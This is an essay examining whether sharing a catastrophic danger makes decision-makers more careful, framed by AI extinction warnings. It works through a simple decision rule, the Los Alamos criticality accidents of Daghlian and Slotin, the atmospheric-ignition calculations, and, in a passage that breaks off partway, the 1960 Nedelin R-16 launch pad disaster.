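# Whether personal exposure to catastrophic risk makes decision-makers more cautious

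## How sharing a danger could make a decider more careful

Personal exposure is the chance that a decision will kill or badly harm the person who made it. A pilot who chooses to fly through a storm has a good deal of exposure, unlike the airline's scheduler, who has none. Someone who would die in a disaster has a strong reason to prevent it, so people often assume that exposure makes deciders careful. But people who shared a danger have sometimes been reckless with it. Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, died in 1946 after bringing a bomb core close to a chain reaction by hand. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, head of the Soviet missile forces, died in 1960 beside a fuelled rocket that he was pressing his men to repair.

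The assumption now matters for artificial intelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported that three researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had said publicly that AI could destroy humanity. One of the three had just resigned. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and both now want slower development, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, ask in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book on the subject, why anyone would build it when "if everyone dies, they die too."

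### The ordinary argument for exposure

The argument for exposing decision-makers to a risk starts with costs that fall on other people. Suppose a driver reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. Economists call the broken leg an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider. If the driver has insurance that pays for every dent, and looks at the phone more often because of it, that is moral hazard, or taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to AI companies. Many harms from AI systems fall on third parties, so the companies may have too little reason to spend money on preventing them.

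If people take too many risks because others bear the losses, making them share those losses could make them more careful. The economist Gordon Tullock joked, according to Gizmodo, that a government that wanted safe driving would require a spike in the middle of every steering wheel. Hammurabi's code, written some 3,800 years ago, prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) consider this the best rule of risk management ever written. They argue that a builder knows more about the foundations than any inspector and can hide a weakness there, so safety has to depend on the builder's own fear. They add that exposure also removes some careless people whom it doesn't frighten, since bad drivers eventually crash and stop driving.

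Taleb and Sandis claim that exposure is necessary but allow that it may not be sufficient. In a footnote, they concede that overconfident chief executives who invest their own money in their companies can take more risk as a result.

Studies of real drivers also leave room for doubt. *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (Weisburd, 2015) used Israeli records in which employers often decided how much cover a driver had, which avoids the problem that careless drivers may choose more insurance. Each $100 reduction in what an accident cost the driver raised the probability of one by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the 16.3 percent average, as the ordinary argument predicts.

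Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, disputes what such figures measure. Insurers see claims rather than driving, and people with better cover may report more of their accidents. Jin used phone sensors to record when drivers for a ride company were holding their phones. When changes in state rules reduced the drivers' insurance, their phone use did not detectably change. Rain also had almost no effect on phone use, although it makes holding a phone at the wheel much more dangerous, physically as well as financially. Then the company sent some of the heaviest phone users a single text message about the habit. Their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still down 15 percent a month later. The message also mentioned possible suspension after passenger complaints, but phone use fell even when no passenger was in the car. When passengers were aboard, the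 message reduced phone use more in the rain. The drivers had faced the danger all along, but they seem to have responded to it only once something made them think about it.

### A rule for going ahead

It helps to write the argument down as a rule. A decider goes ahead if

gain > p × (own loss + w × others' loss)

Here p is the perceived risk, the probability the decider assigns to disaster, which may differ from the true probability. The weight w is how much the decider cares about other people's losses. It is 0 for someone indifferent to them and 1 for someone who minds a stranger's death as much as their own. Exposure raises the own-loss term and changes nothing else.

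Suppose a project is worth 10 units to its director, a disaster would kill ten workers, and each death counts as a loss of 1,000 units. If the director's w is 0.02, the ten deaths weigh 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. A director in a distant office who believes the risk of disaster is 1 in 50 compares a gain of 10 with an expected loss of 200/50 = 4, and goes ahead. If the director works next to the machinery, the disaster would also kill the director, which adds a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is then 1,200/50 = 24, and the director stops the project. But if the director working there believes the risk is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.12, and the director goes ahead.

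Exposure changes the decision only within a fairly narrow range of p. In this example, the director in the distant office stops when p exceeds 1 in 20 and the director beside the machinery stops when it exceeds 1 in 120, so they choose differently only between those values. Exposure also has little effect on somebody who is already conscientious. With a w of 1, the threshold is 1 in 1,000 from the office and 1 in 1,100 from the site.

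### When exposure restrains

Sharing a danger can make deciders more careful only if they believe the risk is large enough to matter. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. In the example above, a director on the site would stop the project using the engineers' estimate (12 against 10), but the managers' estimate gives an expected loss of only about a hundredth of a unit.

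The rule treats p and the gain as independent, which is an optimistic assumption about how people judge risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) lists the tendency to hold beliefs that suit one's interests among the forces behind AI development. If this is right, a bigger gain lowers the perceived risk as well as outweighing it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some AI executives can state a probability of extinction without viscerally expecting that they and their friends will die. If so, the probability they state may not affect their decisions.

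Believing in the danger won't make a decider more careful, though, if restraint would change nothing. Control over the risk is how much the decider's own restraint would lower the chance of disaster, and strictly the rule should use this reduction in place of p. Suppose a rival will run the same machinery next door if the director declines, so that refusing lowers the chance of disaster only from 20 in 1,000 to 18 in 1,000. The loss that the director can avert is then 1,200 × 0.002 = 2.4 units, which is less than the gain of 10, so the director goes ahead despite believing in the danger and being exposed to it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some engineers at AI companies reason this way, but doubt that it explains most of what the companies do.

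The decider must also stand to lose less by refusing than from the danger itself. If the director would lose a post worth 20 units by saying no, going ahead is worth 30, and the expected loss of 24 is no longer enough to prevent it. Competition can increase the loss from refusing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a race. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it also added to that player's own chance of a setback, which could strike only a player who won or tied. The experimenters capped that chance at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose the unsafe move as often under the 90 percent cap as under the 60 percent one. The best predictor of an unsafe move was whether the opponent had just made one. The players were risking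 money in a game, so the result is weak evidence about people who risk their lives, but it does show that a rival's behaviour can matter more than a large change in the player's own risk.

Experiments on fear and persuasion support the same conclusion. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), a meta-analysis, pooled studies that had succeeded in making people take a risk more seriously. On average, their behaviour shifted by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect roughly doubled, to 0.45, when experimenters also strengthened people's belief that a precaution would work and that they could carry it out. Effects were also larger when the precaution was less burdensome.

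### Other sources of boldness

Even where these conditions hold, other things can push a decider towards the danger, and the cases that follow need checking for them.

Habit can make a danger seem smaller, because each success lowers the perceived risk while the true risk stays the same. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and the shuttles had come home. Officials noted that the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning. He compared relying on the earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one round is little comfort for the next.

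Overconfidence can also keep a shared danger from making someone careful, even without a run of luck. Thomas Midgley, who promoted leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares use his case to argue that inventors who harm themselves are not unusual.

One study suggests that people in dangerous positions may be there partly because danger bothers them less. Cain and McKeon (2016), in *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, found that chief executives with private pilot licences lead riskier firms, with share prices that swing more than the executives' pay incentives would explain. These executives accept danger for pleasure, since private flying is over 300 times more likely to kill than a trip by airliner, according to the University of Oregon's *Risky Business*. The finding is a correlation, however, and a volatile share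 price is very different from a catastrophe.

Selection also favors people who underestimate the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), show that when any of several well-meaning agents can launch a venture on their own judgment, one of them will do so more often than is good for the group. If five agents each have a 90 percent chance of correctly seeing that a venture is too dangerous, and they err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Exposing all five to the danger may not help, because whoever goes ahead has failed to see it.

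Pressure can also come from people who are safe themselves. A decider here is anyone whose choice changes the risk. An authoriser sets the goal or the deadline, and an operator carries out the dangerous act. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* explains that the psychologist James Reason drew a similar line between the "blunt end" of an organisation, where managers and regulators sit, and the "sharp end", where pilots and surgeons work. Shuttle managers authorised launches from the ground. Feynman thought that the engineering could not keep up with the flight schedule, and that officials had loosened their safety criteria, often with plausible arguments, to certify flights on time. The astronauts' exposure could not change that unless they could refuse to fly or make the managers listen.

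### Accidents, wars and the end of everyone

Personal exposure is most likely to make a decision-maker more careful when the risk is a local accident. The danger comes from something in the room or on the launch pad, and whoever is in charge can usually remove it by stopping work. Survivors can change the procedure.

In a war, the outcome also depends on what the enemy decides, so a leader who holds back may lower their own chance of being killed or may invite an attack. Defeat can also personally ruin a leader who survives it. Leaders have bunkers, so they may be less exposed than the people they govern.

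*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build human-level AI, distinguishes a catastrophe that kills everyone from an ordinary externality because the harm falls on every competitor alike. Under the rule, even exposure this complete can add little to the weight a decider gives the harm. If a decider gives each stranger's life a weight w of one billionth of their own, eight billion strangers weigh as much as eight of the decider's own lives. Personal exposure adds a ninth, which raises the total by only an eighth. If w is zero, human extinction weighs exactly as much as a car crash that kills the decider. The catastrophe also cannot weed out the careless, as Taleb and Sandis hope exposure will do, because it kills the careful too and leaves nobody to learn from it. And if several developers could each cause it, none of them has full control over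 the risk.

Telling these influences apart requires knowing who made each decision, whether they authorised the activity or carried it out, and who was exposed to the danger, since the decider and the person exposed are often different people. It also requires knowing what changed afterwards and what the deciders believed about the danger beforehand, which matters more than what they said after the harm occurred. A worker who does the same job in the same place the day after a colleague's death is as exposed as he was the day before. If he has become more careful, either he has revised his estimate of the risk or somebody has changed the rules.

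## Los Alamos: assembling bomb cores by hand and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In August 1945, Louis Slotin's friend and assistant Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while testing the core of an atomic bomb by hand at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs. Slotin helped write the accident report and spent many hours at Daghlian's bedside, according to *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016). Nine months to the day after Daghlian's accident, Slotin was handling the same core when a screwdriver slipped, and he too received a fatal dose.

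Personal exposure should restrain people most when the danger is local, as it was here, and Slotin knew exactly what this danger could do to him. Some physicists at the same laboratory also had to consider whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger they shared with everyone alive.

### How a core becomes critical

When a neutron hits a plutonium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, and some escape through the surface of the metal. If each split leads on average to less than one more, the reaction dies out. If the average is exactly one, the reaction sustains itself and the plutonium is critical. If the average is above one, the reaction grows and the plutonium is supercritical.

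How fast the chain reaction grows depends on a small fraction of the neutrons that emerge late, some by several seconds. Just above the critical point, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so a person has time to control it. Slightly further above that point, the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost instantly, are enough by themselves, and the power multiplies faster than anyone can react.

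The core that killed both men was a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium in two halves, too small to be critical on its own. Surrounding it with a reflector brings it closer to critical by bouncing escaping neutrons back into the metal. Tungsten carbide, beryllium and the human body all reflect neutrons, and Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents*, notes that Slotin's arrangement was extremely sensitive to the position of the operator's hands. Experimenters added the reflector bit by bit and watched neutron counters to see how close the core was to critical.

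Popular histories call this work "tickling the dragon's tail". The Atlantic's *The Atomic-Bomb Core That Escaped World War II* (2018) attributes the phrase to Richard Feynman and applies it to Slotin's screwdriver technique. But according to *Criticality Safety*, a later talk by Malenfant on the accidents, Feynman was describing a different experiment. The physicist Otto Frisch had proposed dropping a slug of uranium through a ring of uranium hydride, making the two together supercritical for about a thousandth of a second. Feynman, who was on the committee that reviewed the plan, said it was "just like tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon".

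In the Dragon experiments, Frisch's team stood behind a wall of concrete blocks and released the slug by pulling a cord. Two bursts were much larger than the team intended, and Malenfant puts the resulting doses below 25 rep, an old unit close to the modern rad, which did the team no lasting harm. Daghlian and Slotin both took part, so they had already worked with a wall between themselves and a runaway reaction.

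### Daghlian, August 1945

*The Third Core's Revenge* (Wellerstein, 2013) concludes from Los Alamos's plutonium inventory that the laboratory had made the core for a third atomic bomb to use against Japan. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. On the night of 21 August, Daghlian, who was 24, went back alone to finish an experiment he had started earlier that day. The only other person there was an Army guard, who was not helping and apparently not watching.

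Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around the core. Each weighed 4.4 kilograms, and the last would have brought the stack to 236 kilograms, according to McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*. While he held the last brick over the stack, the counters showed that adding it would make the core supercritical. As he began to draw his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre. He knocked it away at once with his other hand. The accident report, which Slotin helped to write and Wellerstein quotes, records that Daghlian felt a tingling in that hand and saw a blue glow about two inches deep around the assembly. He then took the stack apart.

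McLaughlin and colleagues estimate Daghlian's dose at 510 rem, a unit that weights radiation by the biological harm it does. Without treatment, 400 to 500 rem kills about half the people who receive it. He died on 15 September. The guard received about 50 rem.

Daghlian was acting on his instrument readings in those last seconds, not being reckless. The method was at fault because it required him to hold a heavy brick directly above the core, where dropping it would do the most harm. Fear of the core could make him grip the brick harder, but the method would still be unsafe.

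The laboratory responded by forbidding anyone to do hazardous experiments alone. Zeilig adds that somebody devised two small spacers to stop beryllium shells from closing completely around a core. But Paxton, a physicist who later ran the critical experiments group, records in the history *Thirty-Five Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (1981) that people went on assembling "urgently required" experiments by hand.

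### Slotin, May 1946

By the following spring Slotin led that group, which had moved to a canyon a few miles from the main laboratory. He was 35 and had assembled the core for Trinity, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. He was due to leave for the Crossroads bomb tests at Bikini Atoll and then for the University of Chicago, and he was training the physicist Alvin Graves to replace him.

The best account of 21 May is a memo by Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room. He wrote it a week later, while Slotin was still alive, and Malenfant reprints it. Schreiber and a colleague, Perlman, had come to check initiators, the devices that supply a bomb's first neutrons. Graves came in and talked to Slotin about the assembly work. Graves was planning experiments of his own for when Slotin was away, so he asked for a demonstration. Slotin replied that he didn't have the right materials,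 then remembered that there were plutonium cores in the building for Schreiber's checks. He said he would do a demonstration in beryllium "in about two minutes".

Schreiber said he would leave if Slotin was going to do it in two minutes, but would stay if he took half an hour. He explained in the memo that he had not meant this seriously, because everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgment, and he stayed and went back to his initiators.

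The core sat in a half-shell of beryllium. Slotin lowered a second half-shell over it with his left hand, his thumb hooked into a hole at the top. One edge of the upper shell touched the lower one, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver, which kept the shells from closing. Schreiber expected a slow approach and meant to look up when it became interesting. Two or three minutes after Slotin started, a noise or a sudden movement made him turn. He saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and in the same instant Slotin flipped the upper shell off.

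Slotin died on 30 May. McLaughlin and colleagues put his dose at about 2,100 rem and those of the other seven people in the room at 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37. Estimates at the time were much lower. Philip Morrison, a physicist and friend of Slotin's, wrote in June 1946 that Slotin's average dose was about 800 roentgen-equivalents, give or take 200, and that Graves had received about 200. The Los Alamos Historical Society reproduces Morrison's letters in *The Slotin Accident*.

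The eight people in the room knew very different amounts about what was on the table. Graves stood just behind Slotin's right shoulder. Three other men were around the table, at least two of them running the recording instruments, while Schreiber and Perlman worked at a bench about 15 feet away. The eighth was Patrick Cleary, a security guard whose job was to keep the plutonium in sight. *The blue flash* (Wellerstein, 2016) quotes a statement in which Cleary explained that he had not known what the sphere was. Although he was exposed to the danger, he perceived no risk to act on until he saw the glow and heard a shout, when he ran for the hills.

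Five minutes later, at Slotin's suggestion, Schreiber went back into the room with a handful of film badges, which record radiation, and put them on the assembly. The badges could not measure the dose anyone had already received. Some minutes later he went in again to take readings, and fetched the jackets.

### Whether Slotin was negligent

At least in 1946, Schreiber thought Slotin was not guilty of "criminal negligence" by any possible interpretation. His reasons were that the monitors were running, Slotin had put in wedges to stop the upper shell from dropping, and enough people were watching who had agreed to the procedure by keeping quiet. If anyone did try to assign legal responsibility, Schreiber wanted everyone except Perlman and Cleary to share it equally, himself included, because the rest knew enough to object and hadn't. But he thought Slotin had worked too fast and without a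 rehearsal, and that some people in the room had no need to be there.

The wedges, or spacers, are the weak point in this defence. In a 1961 magazine article excerpted in Zwicker's *The Nuclear Death of a Nuclear Scientist*, Barbara Moon wrote that when the assembly didn't behave as Slotin expected, he improvised by taking out the two spacers and using the screwdriver instead. Wellerstein also believes that Slotin removed a spacer just before the slip. In a third version, which a local writer based on Cleary's account, Slotin was levering the shells apart to get a spacer out when the rest fell out as well. Schreiber was watching his own work and admitted that he couldn't swear to the details. If the spacers were already out, Slotin's grip was the only safeguard left.

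Schreiber was harsher in 1993, when he wrote to Zeilig that Slotin should never have lowered the upper shell onto the lower one. He should have fixed the upper shell in place and raised the lower one towards it, so that a slip would move them apart. Schreiber thought Slotin knew this but "apparently thought he could get by with the simpler assembly". He also wrote that the others had not been aware of the unsafe method until it was too late, which is hard to reconcile with his 1946 claim that they had agreed to it by their silence. He wrote the 1946 memo within days of the event, while his friend was dying, and the letter 47 years later. Both accounts are slanted for obvious reasons, but the point about which shell to move is simple mechanics and doesn't depend on memory.

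Others blamed Slotin sooner. Robert Brode, a physicist who had worked on the bomb's engineering, wrote in September 1946 that he had heard people call the affair a scandal. He gathered that automatic safeguards were missing largely because Slotin had insisted they were unnecessary. Brode was repeating what visitors had told him, so his account is better evidence of what physicists were saying about the accident than of what happened.

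The harshest judgment of the laboratory's management came in 1996, when Malenfant concluded that managers had been negligent in failing to see the need for safety controls and proper procedures, and that familiarity had bred contempt for the hazard. He wrote this for a safety workshop, in the format of a modern weekly incident bulletin and in the present tense, as if Slotin were still in hospital. His account applies the standards of 1996, although it is easy to mistake for the finding of a 1946 inquiry. It also places the guard outside the room, while Schreiber's memo puts him near the table.

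### Why they went on

Evidence from the time best supports habit as the explanation. Slotin had performed this kind of assembly about a dozen times. If each one carried a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal slip, someone would still have a 78 percent chance of completing twelve without an accident (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), so a clean record of that length was as poor a guide to safety as the shuttle's earlier flights. Within days of the death, Morrison, who did not want to disparage Slotin, described the accident to a colleague as "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment", ended by "the usual slip of the hands".

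Schreiber argued that new rules would not prevent more accidents, because people had nominally complied with the old ones. He wanted a continuous campaign to remind people of the danger, and he proposed moving anyone to another job as soon as they stopped being nervous about this one. He assumed that exposure to danger makes people careful only while they are frightened, and that the fear fades as they repeat a task.

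Slotin's standing increased the danger. As group leader he both authorised the experiment and held the screwdriver, so nobody else had to approve what he did. The others relied on his judgement of the risk. Schreiber didn't watch closely because he assumed that Slotin had done this before and knew how far he could safely go. Slotin may in turn have taken the silence of several qualified physicists as a sign that the procedure was acceptable. The rule the laboratory made after Daghlian's death didn't help because it was aimed at people working alone, and Slotin had seven others with him, all of whom were irradiated in the accident.

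The trust in Slotin's skill also had a real basis. Schreiber thought that no neutron monitor then in use at Los Alamos could have triggered a safety device in time. A remotely controlled assembly without some fast way of stopping the reaction might even have exploded. "In this case, Slotin was that safety device," he wrote. McLaughlin and colleagues think Slotin separated the shells in less than half a second, and the Army credited him with saving the others. But Morrison wrote at the time that the physicists did not quite know what had stopped the reaction. Even if Slotin did stop it, acting quickly could limit the burst but couldn't save the person holding the shell.

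Pressure from above explains why the laboratory worked by hand. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* points out that people could change handmade assemblies quickly, and in wartime speed came before safety. By May 1946 the war had been over for nine months, but there was still some hurry because the cores were due to go to Bikini and most of the experienced staff had left. Slotin complained in March that he had become involved in the tests, "much to my disgust", because he was one of the few people left who could put a bomb together. But Graves had asked for this demonstration as a colleague, and nobody senior had requested it. They would have lost very little by waiting for the proper materials.

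APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) presents Slotin as something of a daredevil, and some evidence supports this. K. Z. Morgan, a radiation safety specialist, told Zeilig in 1993 that Slotin had once wanted a reactor at Oak Ridge shut down so that he could adjust an experiment at the bottom of its water tank. When he was told to wait, he stripped to his shorts over the weekend and dived in. Other parts of the legend are false. Slotin let friends believe that he had fought in the Spanish Civil War, but his brother said he had only been on a walking tour. A former assistant remembered that Slotin always insisted on taking the greatest risk himself. This was conscientious in a way, but dangerous when other people were standing around him.

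The most quoted evidence that Slotin ignored a warning is also the weakest. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who built the first reactor, supposedly told him that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on. APS News, Wellerstein and Zeilig all repeat the story without giving a source, and Zeilig words it differently. Fermi may well have said something like it, but Slotin's death within the year made it a better story to tell. Schreiber's joke about leaving, which he wrote down a week after making it, is much firmer evidence that people in the room could see the danger and stayed anyway.

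Exposure may still have made the experimenters more cautious. They used counters and spacers, and while the two accidents are famous because men died in them, nobody keeps a record of the assemblies that a frightened physicist decided not to attempt. The accidents do show that knowing the consequences of a slip is different from believing that a slip is likely. Slotin had watched the consequences for weeks at Daghlian's bedside. If he blamed the accident on Daghlian being tired and alone at night with a heavy brick, he could still have thought that his own risk was much the same as before.

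### The end of hand assembly

After the second accident, the laboratory's deputy director stopped all hand assembly. According to Paxton, from April 1947 the experiments took place in a building a quarter of a mile from the control room, and nobody was allowed within that distance while they were running. Radiation spreads out as it travels, so moving from 1 metre to 400 metres away reduces the dose about 160,000 times, even before the air absorbs any. Managers had to approve a detailed procedure for each experiment, and any member of the crew could stop the work. The machines used gravity to separate the parts if something failed, a principle Schreiber later accused Slotin of ignoring.

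The accidents continued but no longer injured anyone. In February 1951, two masses of uranium swung together under water and produced about 10¹⁷ fissions, roughly thirty times as many as Slotin's burst, but McLaughlin and colleagues report that nobody received a dose. The person at the controls during the first of these remote accidents cried out "a disaster!", though the accident had no consequences. By 1981, Paxton could report thirty years of critical assembly work without a death or disabling injury from radiation. Accidents with similar metal assemblies killed two people at the Soviet laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and one at Sarov, in Russia, in 1997.

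Distance also made the experimenters bolder. In 1953 they began pushing a bare uranium assembly called Lady Godiva past the point where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Paxton calls this "a previously forbidden region" and says that entering it depended on keeping people away. They produced about a thousand bursts this way and twice went beyond the safe limit, the second time ruining the uranium. Protection encouraged risk-taking here, as insurance may do for drivers, but everyone was better off because the protection far outweighed the added risk. Relying on fear to keep the physicists careful would have required keeping them close to the core.

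Graves's later career suggests that a close escape doesn't always make someone more cautious. He had been careful before the accident, asking for a post far from the explosion at the Trinity test because his wife, also a physicist, was seven months pregnant. In the accident he was closest to Slotin, suffered severe radiation sickness and lost some of his hair. He then became scientific director or deputy director of most American nuclear tests from 1948 through the 1950s. Eileen Welsome, in her history *The Plutonium Files* (1999), quotes him dismissing the risks of fallout as "concocted in the minds of weak malingerers". He was more measured before a congressional committee, where he accepted that radiation made cancer more likely, though perhaps not by much. He may have concluded from his own recovery that people could survive a lot of radiation. He was also now an authoriser, defending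 a programme whose fallout landed mostly on other people.

### The danger that everyone shared

In the summer of 1942, before the laboratory existed, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley to discuss whether an atomic bomb would work. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion would release more heat, and if that was enough to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction would spread around the world. The hydrogen in the oceans might ignite in the same way. Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and soon found unjustified assumptions in them.

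Oppenheimer had meanwhile taken the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb research at Chicago. Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that they agreed nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. He wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

The calculation compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gain is larger. Physicists at Los Alamos went over the question again before Trinity. The full argument is in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report sets out the same reasoning, but it is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it can't have reassured anyone beforehand.

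Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. A bomb big enough to heat the air that much would introduce another form of energy loss, which would raise the ratio again. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

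The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. LA-602 supports Bethe to the extent that it contains no probability. The ratio of 1.6 between losses and gains is a safety margin, and nobody can convert it into a chance of disaster without knowing how wrong the inputs might be. Compton may have been telling Buck how safe he would have needed the test to be, or she may have misunderstood him.

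Bethe was right about the physics, but people in 1945 could conclude that igniting the atmosphere was impossible only by trusting a calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when experts calculate that a risk is tiny, the chance that their calculation is flawed can be much larger than the risk they calculated. Los Alamos physicists made this kind of error in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

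If the risk really had been three in a million, it would have been negligible to a physicist thinking only of his own survival, since an American of the time faced about the same risk of dying in road traffic each week. But with some 2.3 billion people alive, the expected loss would have been about 7,000 lives. The physicists therefore had almost no reason to hesitate on their own account, and whatever caution Compton felt must have come from caring about everybody else, which is how he described it.

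The theorists handled this danger much better than Slotin handled his. They calculated the risk before anyone built anything, and a second person checked the calculations. They had no earlier safe explosions to make them complacent, and no expert whose manual skill could be trusted in place of an argument. Checking also took only a few theorists and a short time. The answer allowed the project to continue, so no one found out whether Compton would have kept to his condition if Bethe had found the risk too high.

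The night before the Trinity test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. This annoyed General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior overseers, watched the test from about ten miles away. The light was so bright, and lasted so much longer than he had expected, that he first thought the air had caught fire.

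## Marshal Nedelin and the R-16 launch pad explosion of 1960

Marshal Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, died on 24 October 1960 when the second stage of a fuelled R-16 missile ignited above him on the launch pad. He had no repairs to make there, but had gone to sit beside the men who were working on the missile. He had the authority to stop the work, and draining the missile would have removed the danger. His case counts against the idea that sharing a danger makes senior people careful.

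### The missile and the anniversary

The R-16 was meant to be the first practical Soviet intercontinental missile. Its predecessor, the R-7, used liquid oxygen, which crews could load only shortly before launch. Preparing an R-7 took more than 20 hours, according to a Baikonur launch site veteran's history published by KPI, the polytechnic institute in Kyiv. The Soviet Union deployed only four R-7s as weapons (Oberg, 1990, *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*).

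The R-16 burned UDMH fuel with an oxidiser based on nitric acid. According to The Space Review's *Unleashing hell*, a crew could leave the missile fuelled for a few days, so it could stand ready to fire in a crisis. But the two liquids ignite as soon as they touch, are poisonous, and corrode the seals in pumps and valves. The test missile held more than 120 tonnes of them.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, badly wanted this missile. Shortly before the test, he boasted at the United Nations that his country was producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". Siddiqi (2000) points out in *Challenge to Apollo* that this was untrue of intercontinental missiles. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Nedelin and the missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, hoped to present Khrushchev with a successful launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

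The deadline may have been Nedelin's own idea. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which draws on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that Nedelin moved up the original target of July 1961. If so, he created some of the pressure he was under. He also reported to Khrushchev on the preparations every day, so he would have had to explain any delay almost at once.

### Fuelling and the first faults

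A State Commission, a temporary body of officials from the institutions involved, oversaw the test. Nedelin chaired the commission, and his deputies included Yangel and Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the launch site. The missile had had problems since it arrived in September. Specialists tested it from morning until late at night, and then factory workers modified it.

The crew raised the missile on the pad on 21 October and fuelled it on the 23rd. Everyone not needed for the launch was supposed to leave by then, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. RussianSpaceWeb reports that neither Gerchik nor the officer responsible for the R-16 tests felt able to enforce the rule in front of Nedelin, their superior. Around the same time, the crew found fuel leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged this acceptable and assigned men from a chemical unit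 to contain it.

At about six that evening the crew started preparing the engines. Membranes kept the propellants out of the pipes leading to the engines until small explosive charges burst the membranes. According to KPI, the testers had no instrument to show which membranes had burst, so they listened for the bangs from the dark tail of the missile. When the crew sent a command to burst a membrane on the second stage's oxidiser line, one on the first stage's fuel line burst instead. Then charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off without a command, causing a flash near the engine and a smell of burnt gunpowder. The testers blamed the first fault on the control panel and traced the second to melted insulation and a short circuit in the device that distributed current.

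Nobody was hurt, but the fuel had reached seals that it would eventually ruin, so the missile could stay on the pad for another day or two at most.

### The decision to repair it on the pad

Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, a department chief at the range, recommended draining the missile, making it safe and sending it back to the factory. *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, an article based on Chertok's account, reports that several people present had the rank and knowledge to support him, but none did. Gerchik later claimed that his team had also proposed draining it. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to do such things in a nuclear war.

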